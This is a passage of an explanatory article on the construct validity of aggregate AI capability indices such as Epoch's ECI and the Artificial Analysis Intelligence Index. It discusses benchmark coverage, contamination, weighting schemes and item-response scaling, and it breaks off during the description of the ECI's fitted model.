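# Construct validity of aggregate AI capability indices

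## What an aggregate capability index is, and what makes one valid

An aggregate capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as 55 competition maths problems or a few hundred real bugs from open-source software. Nearly all the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers use these indices to rank models and to track how fast the field is moving. The US government uses one to compare American and Chinese models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, consults one when judging whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold.

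Most of these users read the index as a measure of something nobody can observe directly, usually called general capability or intelligence, and care little about the benchmarks themselves. Psychologists call such an unobservable property a construct, and they face the same problem when they measure human intelligence and personality. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and produces its own index, likens that index to an IQ test.

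### Why combine benchmarks

Single benchmarks do not stay useful for long. Models score close to zero on a hard new test, but within months or a few years the leading ones score so near 100% that the test no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation. A saturated test can make models look equally capable when they are not. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on maths problems from a Stanford tournament and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

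When the top models master a test, an index can replace it with a harder one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, did this in version 4.0 of its index, dropping three widely used tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After enough replacements, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but they can still be compared through the models released between them. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2024 model both took an old test, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model both took a newer one, the 2024 model's two scores give an estimate of how much harder the newer test is. That estimate makes it possible to place all three models on one scale. Epoch AI combines its benchmarks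 in this way, using many overlapping models instead of one.

Coverage is patchy even among models of the same age. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations only on models it can access, which excludes systems that companies kept in-house, and it prioritises leading releases. Developers choose which of their results to publish. A plain average of the available scores would favour a model that had skipped the hard tests. The choice of tests can also greatly affect how capable a model appears. By the developer's own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with American models two months old, but on the suite that CAISI (2026) had fixed in advance, it was level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

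Combining benchmarks also has a statistical argument behind it. Individual benchmarks have faults, such as wrong answer keys, questions that leaked into training data, and scores that shift when someone rewords a question. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many separate measurements should still improve the estimate of a capability, by the law of large numbers. That works for faults that differ from test to test, but not for a fault that most of the tests share. Heavy practice on public benchmarks by one developer could easily be such a fault.

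### The main indices

Four indices cover most of the range of current methods. The simplest is a weighted average, in which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each. The other three draw on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Educational testers developed IRT for students and exam questions, and here AI models take the place of the students. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's index as a fork of Epoch's that runs on internal benchmark results.

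| Index and version | Producer | Inputs | Method | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), December 2026 | Epoch AI | 41 benchmarks; at least 4 results per model | Joint estimate of model capability and benchmark difficulty | Compare general capability over periods longer than one benchmark's useful life |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Artificial Analysis | 9 evaluations in 4 categories | Weighted average | Summarise overall language model intelligence so that users can compare models |
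| Overall capability scale, July 2026 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks, 35 models | IRT on single questions and tasks | Compare a new model with past leading US and Chinese models |
| Anthropic ECI (AECI), September 2026 | Anthropic | Internal benchmark results | Epoch's method, refitted to Anthropic's data | Track how fast Anthropic's models improve |

According to NIST's page on the centre, CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its tasks include assessing the capabilities of US and adversary systems.

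Combining several scores into a single number loses information. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, records an overall score of 26.0 for Mistral's Large 4, the average of 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general questions, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. That average is not very useful to someone choosing a model to draft business documents or to someone choosing one for physics calculations, because they would care about different scores.

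Two other measures often appear beside these indices. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to a question they have asked and asks which is better. It uses many such votes to compute ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Arena ratings measure voters' preferences, which depend partly on capability but also on tone and layout. The ratings can also be manipulated. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted the leaderboard. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

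METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A horizon of two hours has a plain meaning that an ECI of 150 lacks, but time horizons are based on a narrower set of tasks, mostly in software.

### Validity belongs to a use

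Construct validity goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They asked how to check a test when no better measurement exists to compare it with. An engineer can check a new thermometer against a trusted one, but nobody has a trusted measure of anxiety or of general capability. Cronbach and Meehl proposed starting with a theory of how the property relates to things one can observe, then testing whether the scores fit the theory's predictions. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong, and it can be hard to tell which. On this view, researchers validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test by itself.

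In 1989, Samuel Messick extended the idea from inferences to actions. He defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from a score and what they do with it, and he counted the consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. Some theorists thought this definition was too broad. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid as long as the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in scores. This narrower view raises the difficult question of whether "general capability" is one thing that could cause differences in AI index scores. Messick's definition is more helpful to someone deciding what to do with a score.

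The same index can be valid for ranking models and invalid for setting a legal threshold. For example, a law meant to address cyberattacks might require extra safeguards for every model with an ECI above 150. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. A model trained to find software vulnerabilities, and good at little else, could therefore score far below 150, and the law would not cover it even though it is the kind of model the drafters had in mind. This would not make the ECI any worse at ranking general-purpose models.

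Validity also differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. A do-nothing agent should score 38% every time it is tested on those tasks, so the score is almost perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of skill at booking flights.

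The error bars on an index mostly reflect its reliability. Anthropic computes 95% intervals for the AECI by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals measure how much a score depends on which of the available benchmarks are included. A flaw shared by all the benchmarks would not widen them.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content coverage concerns whether the tests sample the whole construct or only the part that is easy to score. The Artificial Analysis index is mainly text-based and in English, so a high score is poor evidence that a model works well in Swahili. The company reports multilingual performance separately. Gaps can be much larger. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Questions about the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) made up 61.6%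 of the relevant coverage. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, and no weighting method can make an index measure a capability that none of its tests cover.

Convergent validity is evidence from agreement between different measures of the same construct. If the ECI and METR's time horizon rise together across models, that is evidence that both measure capability, and the evidence is stronger the fewer tasks the two measures share.

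Its counterpart is discriminant validity, which requires measures of different constructs to agree less than measures of the same one. If software and maths scores always rose and fell together, they would give no reason to think they measured different things. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models of most generations did better on software benchmarks, and worse on maths ones, than their general ECI would predict. This evidence is modest, though, because the maths scores of two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, are within one point of their general scores.

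Criterion validity is evidence that a test score predicts an outside outcome that people care about. An index would have it if, for example, software teams that switched to a higher-scoring model then finished more work. Such evidence is scarce. Caban cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred measures, and only 15% covered both.

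### Five claims people make with an index

An index needs more or less of this evidence depending on what someone wants to claim with it. The five claims below run from least to most demanding.

1. *Model A ranks above model B.* This takes reliable scores and a set of tests that treats both models fairly. Epoch AI needs only rankings and dates to report that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 and that no model since has led for as long. Close calls are harder. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the AECI, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00, and Opus 5 at 160.73, with an interval from 157.35 to 167.11. The overlap alone does not settle whether the order is real, because leaving out a benchmark can shift both models in the same direction. One would want an interval for the difference.

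2. *The gap between them has a meaningful size.* Now the units have to mean something. Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and it noted that when the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On CAISI's scale, 400 points stand for a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. The centre's May 2026 scores of 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore imply odds about 14 times as high for GPT-5.5, if the statistical model fits. A 10-point gap in a weighted average has no comparable interpretation.

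3. *Progress is speeding up.* Equal steps must now stay equal over years, through every change of benchmarks. If the scale stretches towards the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, that October. The second measure helps, since a distortion peculiar to the ECI's scale would not appear in it.

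4. *The score predicts real work or real harm.* Here only criterion evidence will do, and a good ranking does not guarantee it. Anthropic has an internal test, CoBench, that asks models to diagnose problems its engineers actually solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Opus 5, the reverse of their order on the AECI. Anthropic suspects an artefact of the test, as its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, and the AECI gap is small anyway. Still, anyone relying on the index alone would have expected the opposite result.

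5. *The score can trigger a decision.* Besides all the rest, this requires a case for the particular cut-off, including what a mistake on either side of it would cost. The AECI interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, so a line at 160 would leave open which side the model falls on. Anthropic does not use the index as a trigger by itself. It reads the AECI alongside internal measures of research speed when it asks whether AI is dramatically accelerating its own development, and it gives most weight to its staff's daily experience when it asks whether a model could replace them. A decision also gives people a reason to push the score up. The newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes index results as having a very direct effect on the share price of Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can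 download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. A threshold with legal force would add to that pressure, and evidence of validity from before the law took effect might not hold afterwards.

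## Stating what the index measures and choosing its benchmarks

The producer of an index has to decide whether it is a reflective or a formative measure before choosing any benchmarks. A reflective measure estimates an underlying trait that causes the scores. A formative measure summarises parts that someone has decided matter, whether or not they have a common cause. This decision affects which benchmarks belong in the index and whether replacing a few of them makes it a different index.

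### Reflective and formative measures

IQ tests are the usual example of a reflective measure. Psychologists suppose that a person's general intelligence affects how well they do at reasoning, vocabulary and memory tasks, so results on these tasks should correlate across people. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, is formative. It adds up ratings of breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, point out that the score is equally useful whether or not these signs correlate. A doctor wants to know about weak breathing even if it is unrelated to muscle tone.

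In the simplest reflective model, an AI model's score on benchmark *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*C* + *e*ᵢ

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and *e*ᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If the *e* terms are unrelated to *C* and to one another, the covariance of benchmarks *i* and *j* is *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ times the variance of *C*. Benchmarks that depend on capability must therefore correlate with each other. One that correlates with none of the rest counts against the claim that a single trait lies behind them all, unless it is merely saturated and has little variation left. A formative index is just

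*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

with weights *w* that its producer sets. This is a definition, and no pattern of correlations can count against it.

Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox used this distinction in 1991 to criticise textbook rules for selecting test questions, such as requiring the questions to correlate with each other. That rule suits a reflective measure but can ruin a formative one. Blotenberg and colleagues describe how researchers compared two ways of choosing questions for an asthma questionnaire, by patients' opinions and by statistical criteria. The two methods had 20 questions in common, but using the statistical criteria alone would have excluded several that mattered a lot to patients. An AI index could lose a hallucination test in the same way if models' tendency to make things up did not correlate with their skill at maths.

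Replacing a benchmark also has different consequences for reflective and formative indices. *Indexing vs. Measuring* compares a thermometer with a consumer price index. A thermometer still measures temperature if another liquid replaces the mercury, but removing all electronics from the basket of goods changes what the price index measures. On this view, if Artificial Analysis's index is formative, the company started a new index under an old name when it dropped three saturated tests. Epoch's replacements don't change what its index measures if its benchmarks all reflect one trait.

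Comparing models that took different tests raises a similar problem. Until 2021, the US agency that runs Medicare gave hospitals star ratings based on sets of indicators that varied widely between hospitals, and hospitals that reported more measures were less likely to get five stars. According to Blotenberg and colleagues, such comparisons are fair only if every indicator measures the same underlying property. The ECI includes models with as few as four results, often on different benchmarks, so unlike an average over a fixed set of tests, it relies on the reflective assumption.

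A different weakness of formative measures is that "overall" can mean almost anything. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupational prestige. Researchers who pick the weights that best predict life expectancy may get a very different composite from researchers who want to predict happiness. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* argues that this is acceptable as long as each composite is tailored to a stated outcome. By that standard, a formative index of "overall capability" is underspecified. An index meant to show which models will be useful to accountants should contain different benchmarks from one meant to show which models could help with cyberattacks.

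### What the producers say they measure

Epoch AI is the clearest about wanting a reflective measure. It says the ECI, like an IQ test, should capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Yet in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, which they write is "of course not the case". They made this assumption to find out whether the simplest version of the method would be informative, and were encouraged that the results seemed to match expert opinion.

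These two positions are compatible if one reads the single trait as an approximation, whose accuracy is then an empirical question. There is also a question of what the trait is. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes it as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it. Scores could rise more than capability if, for example, developers trained their models heavily on benchmark-like questions.

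CAISI and Anthropic also use statistical models with a single trait, but fitting such a model does not show that the trait exists. Stenner, Burdick and Stone make this point about Rasch analysis, a simple form of IRT, in *Formative and Reflective Models*. Rasch analysis works from correlations, so it cannot show what causes the differences in scores. Testing that requires changing the supposed cause and checking whether the scores change too. This is easier with AI than with people, since a developer can train larger and smaller versions of a model by the same recipe. Ho and colleagues find that estimated capability rises with training compute, but this does not establish a single trait, because more compute could improve many separate abilities at once.

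The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a formative measure, although its name suggests a reflective one. Its calculation doesn't require knowledge work, coding, science and general questions to have anything in common. A buyer can reasonably use it as a summary of those four areas, but interpreting it as a measurement of intelligence requires more evidence.

### Starting from a theory of abilities

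Epoch largely works with existing benchmarks. The alternative is to start from a theory of what general ability consists of and then look for tests of it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI with at least the range and level of mental skills of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

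The list has ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in maths and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

This approach is harder to cheat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that, because the domains come from prior theory, nobody can narrow them after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition. Comparing the tests with a list of domains also makes gaps easier to notice.

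Index designers who start from a theory must still choose which abilities to measure. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They sensibly wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs, but a company building household robots might include those abilities. The theory also describes how abilities cluster in people, and they may cluster differently in AI systems.

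The main objection to the total is that it lets strengths make up for complete failures. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. It earns nine points towards general intelligence for speed, although it cannot retain anything new between sessions.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores, using the generalised mean

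*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores count for more. The average becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, Fourati's figure for the ordinary average, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

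The objection is good, but the new number has problems too. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with an arbitrary tiny positive value. With one zero among ten domains, a replacement value ten times larger would multiply GPT-5's geometric mean by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, raising it from 16% to 20% without any change in GPT-5. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18%, in different versions, on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

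Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, which amounts to admitting that the total is not enough by itself. Reporting every score seems better than using a stricter average, because readers can see what is missing and decide whether they care.

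### Choosing the benchmarks

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Some of these criteria fit a reflective index better than others. Chess puzzles, which are on Epoch's list, have little economic value but could still be a good sign of an underlying trait. Widely used benchmarks provide plenty of data, but developers are more likely to have trained for them. Epoch AI also considered convenience, starting its own testing with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the maths test MATH Level 5 partly because they were easy to run.

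The list of benchmarks has grown quickly from the 38 used in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which comes from the same configuration file as the index, now lists 59, though Epoch's overview page still gives 41. Eight of the 59 are maths tests, and four of those are tiers or versions of FrontierMath. At least seven more test coding. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their original set was probably biased towards domains such as maths and reasoning. One likely reason is that computers can easily check answers in maths and coding, whereas judging a legal argument or a lesson plan takes an expert.

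Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in their method, so a subject's influence on the index depends partly on how many benchmarks cover it. Recent additions have broadened the range of subjects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks, including ones on cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and that seven of the latest fed into the ECI. The current list also includes METR's time horizon, which makes agreement between that measure and the ECI less impressive than if the ECI did not use it.

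Artificial Analysis sets its categories before choosing tests, so adding a coding test would leave coding's share of the total at a quarter. That share reflects a judgement about how much coding matters. Maths, images and speech have no categories of their own.

Outsiders cannot do a similar check on Anthropic's index because most of its inputs are private. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, according to notes about Epoch AI on data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website. Its coverage may well be better than Epoch's, but only Anthropic can verify this.

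### Auditing coverage

A coverage audit compares the benchmarks in an index with what its users want to claim. It has four steps.

1. *Write down the claim and list the domains it needs.* The list can come from a theory or from a law, as in the EU AI Act audit that Caban cites. It can also come from the people who will use the score. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, drew 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, then asked 410 employees how much each one mattered in their work.

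2. *Map the benchmarks to the domains.* It is best to do this question by question, because a benchmark's name can mislead. A maths word problem also tests reading. Prunty and colleagues had a language model rate how much of each capability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that only a small minority of people reach). This may sound circular, but the model only applies rubrics that people wrote, and experts can check a sample of its ratings.

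3. *Check the difficulty.* If all the benchmarks in a domain are saturated, the domain is effectively empty for the newest models.

4. *Report the empty and thin domains beside the score.* The producer can then add benchmarks or make a narrower claim.

Suppose someone wanted to use the ECI to claim that a model has the general mental abilities of an educated adult. The ten domains from *A Definition of AGI* would be a reasonable list to start from. A rough mapping by benchmark gives this:

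| Domain | Examples from Epoch's list |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU, OpenBookQA, ScienceQA |
| Reading and writing | SuperGLUE, LAMBADA, Lech Mazur Writing |
| Maths | FrontierMath (4 entries), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, ProofBench |
| On-the-spot reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Working memory | Fiction.liveBench |
| Long-term memory storage | No clear example |
| Long-term memory retrieval | SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA |
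| Visual processing | GeoBench, VPCT |
| Auditory processing | No clear example |
| Speed | None |

The ECI could not support the claim, because three domains have few or no benchmarks. The index omits speed by design. Epoch AI takes a model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a model that needs an hour to answer can score as high as one that needs a second. Reading and writing is covered less well than it appears, since SuperGLUE and LAMBADA are old tests that don't distinguish between current models.

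Many of Epoch's benchmarks also fit no row in the audit. It has no rows for software engineering, cybersecurity or office work because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how. The claim that a model can do a programmer's job would need a different list, which the ECI would cover much better.

### How faults in the benchmarks reach the total

Good coverage is of little use if the benchmarks are poor. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. The standard was low, since authors could meet it by suggesting that their design better captured what users wanted. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.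 Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures may not carry over to Epoch's list. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and agreement between reviewers who coded the same papers was only moderate. But Bean and colleagues did examine GSM8K, one of Epoch's 59 benchmarks, and judged it generally valid for grade-school maths. They were less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

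How much a fault changes the overall score depends mainly on how many benchmarks have that fault. In a plain average of 59 benchmarks, a fault that adds 10 points to one score raises the average by only 0.17 points, while a fault that adds 2 points to every score raises it by 2.

**Wrong answer keys** usually affect only one benchmark, but the effect can be severe. Epoch AI reports that the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4. If a model gets no credit on the faulty questions, its highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 is 57%. Epoch rescales the results so that this maximum counts as 100%, which turns a raw score of 40% into about 70%. The correction works only for errors that someone has found, and it assumes that the faulty questions were about as hard as the others. Without the correction, the ceiling would make the statistical model overestimate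 the benchmark's difficulty and make the best models look more alike than they are.

Scoring rules can also affect what a benchmark measures. On the science test GPQA Diamond, where random guessing should give 25%, Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% because it often failed to put its answers in the required format. Part of the later improvement on the test could therefore come from models following instructions better.

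**Contamination** means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It is more worrying for an index than wrong answer keys because it can affect many public benchmarks at once. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that years of work on a popular benchmark favour methods that happen to suit it, which has much the same effect. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. Newer models have had more chances to train on old questions, so contamination probably makes progress look faster than it is.

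Evaluators can reword the questions, write new ones or keep some private. But fewer people can spot mistakes in the answer key when the questions are private. Most of FrontierMath is private, which may have made its errors harder to find.

**Unrealistic tasks** are the hardest fault to correct by averaging across benchmarks, because so many benchmarks share it. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Exam rules can also make questions unrepresentative. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on it is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers, and the mock AIME on Epoch's list probably has the same limitation.

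Benchmarks for AI agents, which must carry out tasks and not just answer questions, look more realistic, but many have faults too. The review Caban cites found task-design flaws in seven of ten such benchmarks. Replacing exams with agent benchmarks could therefore improve an index's coverage but make its individual scores less trustworthy, at least until someone has checked the tasks.

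## Putting benchmarks on one scale and weighting them

Benchmark results come in different units. A model might solve 40% of a set of coding tasks, answer 85% of the questions in a multiple-choice exam correctly and have an Elo rating of 1,300 for its business reports. To combine these results, the producer of an index has to convert them to a common scale and decide how much each one counts. Changing the scale usually changes the weights as well.

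### Plain averages

The simplest method is to express every result as a percentage and take the mean. Anyone can check the arithmetic and easily see why a model's average went up. The method also appears neutral, since every benchmark has the same nominal weight.

In practice, benchmarks whose scores vary more have more influence on an average. Suppose models range from 10% to 90% on one test and from 80% to 90% on another. If the two tests are averaged, the first can separate two models by up to 40 points and the second by only 5. Guessing also narrows the range. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%, which leaves 75 points for real differences. The usual correction is (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *s* is the score and *g* is the score from guessing. It turns 40% on such a test into 20% and leaves 100% unchanged.

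Weights can decide which of two models comes out ahead. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Coding | Maths | Office work | Plain average | Average if coding counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 40% | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 55% | 55.0 | 53.8 |

Model B has the higher plain average. Model A comes out ahead if coding counts for half and maths and office work for a quarter each, a weighting that a software company might reasonably prefer. If maths and office work always have equal weights, the order switches when coding's weight reaches about 38%. The right weighting depends on what someone wants the models for, so it can't be determined from the scores alone.

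Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each wins on at least one benchmark, because a model that leads on all of them would win under any set of positive weights. Benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. Reasonable changes to the weights are therefore more likely to reorder close rivals than to move a weak model to the top.

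### Weights that the producer chooses

The four categories of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index have equal weight, but the tests within them do not. Artificial Analysis also publishes six occupational indices, which reuse many of the same tests with different weights. The table compares the main index with two of the occupational ones.

| Test | What it involves | Intelligence Index | Legal | Strategy and operations |
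|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long documents | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 15% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific command-line tasks | 15% | – | – |
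| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, knowledge | Factual questions | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | 15% | – |

The category names can obscure some of the skills that raise a model's score on the main index. Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but its tasks take place on a command line, like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Together the two tests make up a quarter of the index, as much as a whole category. A model that got better at command-line work in general would probably score higher in both coding and science.

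The conversion to a common scale also affects how much a test counts. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 5 percentage points to the AA-Briefcase score and, at the test's published weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points for models whose scores stay between 0 and 1, even though the published weight would be the same. The company says it may change the formula's reference values as models improve.

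The published weights change quickly too. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the weight in version 4.1 to GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, and 14% to τ³-Bench Banking. Neither is in the current version. Tests with no successor of the same name in version 5.0.1 made up 54% of the weight in version 4.1. A model's total can therefore change even if the model doesn't, which is why Raschka keeps scores from different versions separate.

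Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights in its occupational indices on how often a capability comes up in a field's real tasks, using a list of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The weights vary widely between indices, so a 20-point gain on AutomationBench-AA raises the strategy and operations index by 7 points but the legal index by only 1.

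Unlike the weights in a general index, these have a stated purpose, but the frequency of a task is an imperfect guide to its importance. A lawyer may cite only a few cases in a week, yet a single invented citation could do serious harm. A test may also fit an occupation poorly, which careful weighting cannot fix. AA-Briefcase makes up 25% of the healthcare index, where it represents work with health records and pharmacy systems, but its 91 tasks are set in four business scenarios.

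### Standardised scores and ranks

One way to stop benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating the index is to standardise the scores. For each benchmark, the producer subtracts the mean score of all models from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On any benchmark, a standardised score of +1 then means that the model scored one standard deviation above the mean.

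Dividing scores by their standard deviation also weights the benchmarks. In the example above, suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for coding and maths and 20 points for office work. Model A's lead in coding becomes 2 standard deviations, while model B's leads become 1 in maths and 0.75 in office work. Model A now wins, as it would if the producer had kept the raw percentages and weighted coding and maths at 40% each and office work at 20%.

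The implicit weights that standardising gives benchmarks depend on which models are in the sample. Adding a few very weak models to one benchmark would widen its spread and reduce its influence on comparisons between strong models. Saturation can give a benchmark too much influence. If every model scores between 96% and 98%, the standard deviation might be less than a point, and standardising would turn small chance differences into large ones.

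Averaging ranks removes units, but it also discards the size of each lead. If models A and B are the only two in the sample, B has the better average rank because it wins two of the three tests. If five more models are added that score between A and B on coding but not on the other tests, A is six places ahead of B on coding and one place behind on each of the others. A now has the better average rank, though neither model has changed. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count, and this kind of reversal is a well-known flaw.

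Ranks are even worse for measuring progress. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis imagines a developer that could release one big advance as a single model or as 100 small upgrades. The 100 upgrades would look like 100 times as much progress on a scale of ranks.

### The model behind the ECI

Averages treat a score of 60% the same way whether the test was easy or hard, unless someone adjusts for it. A fitted model estimates the difficulty of the tests from the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the ECI:

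expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *a* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When *C* equals *D*, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with *C* along an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

The slope determines how quickly a model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its ECI. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

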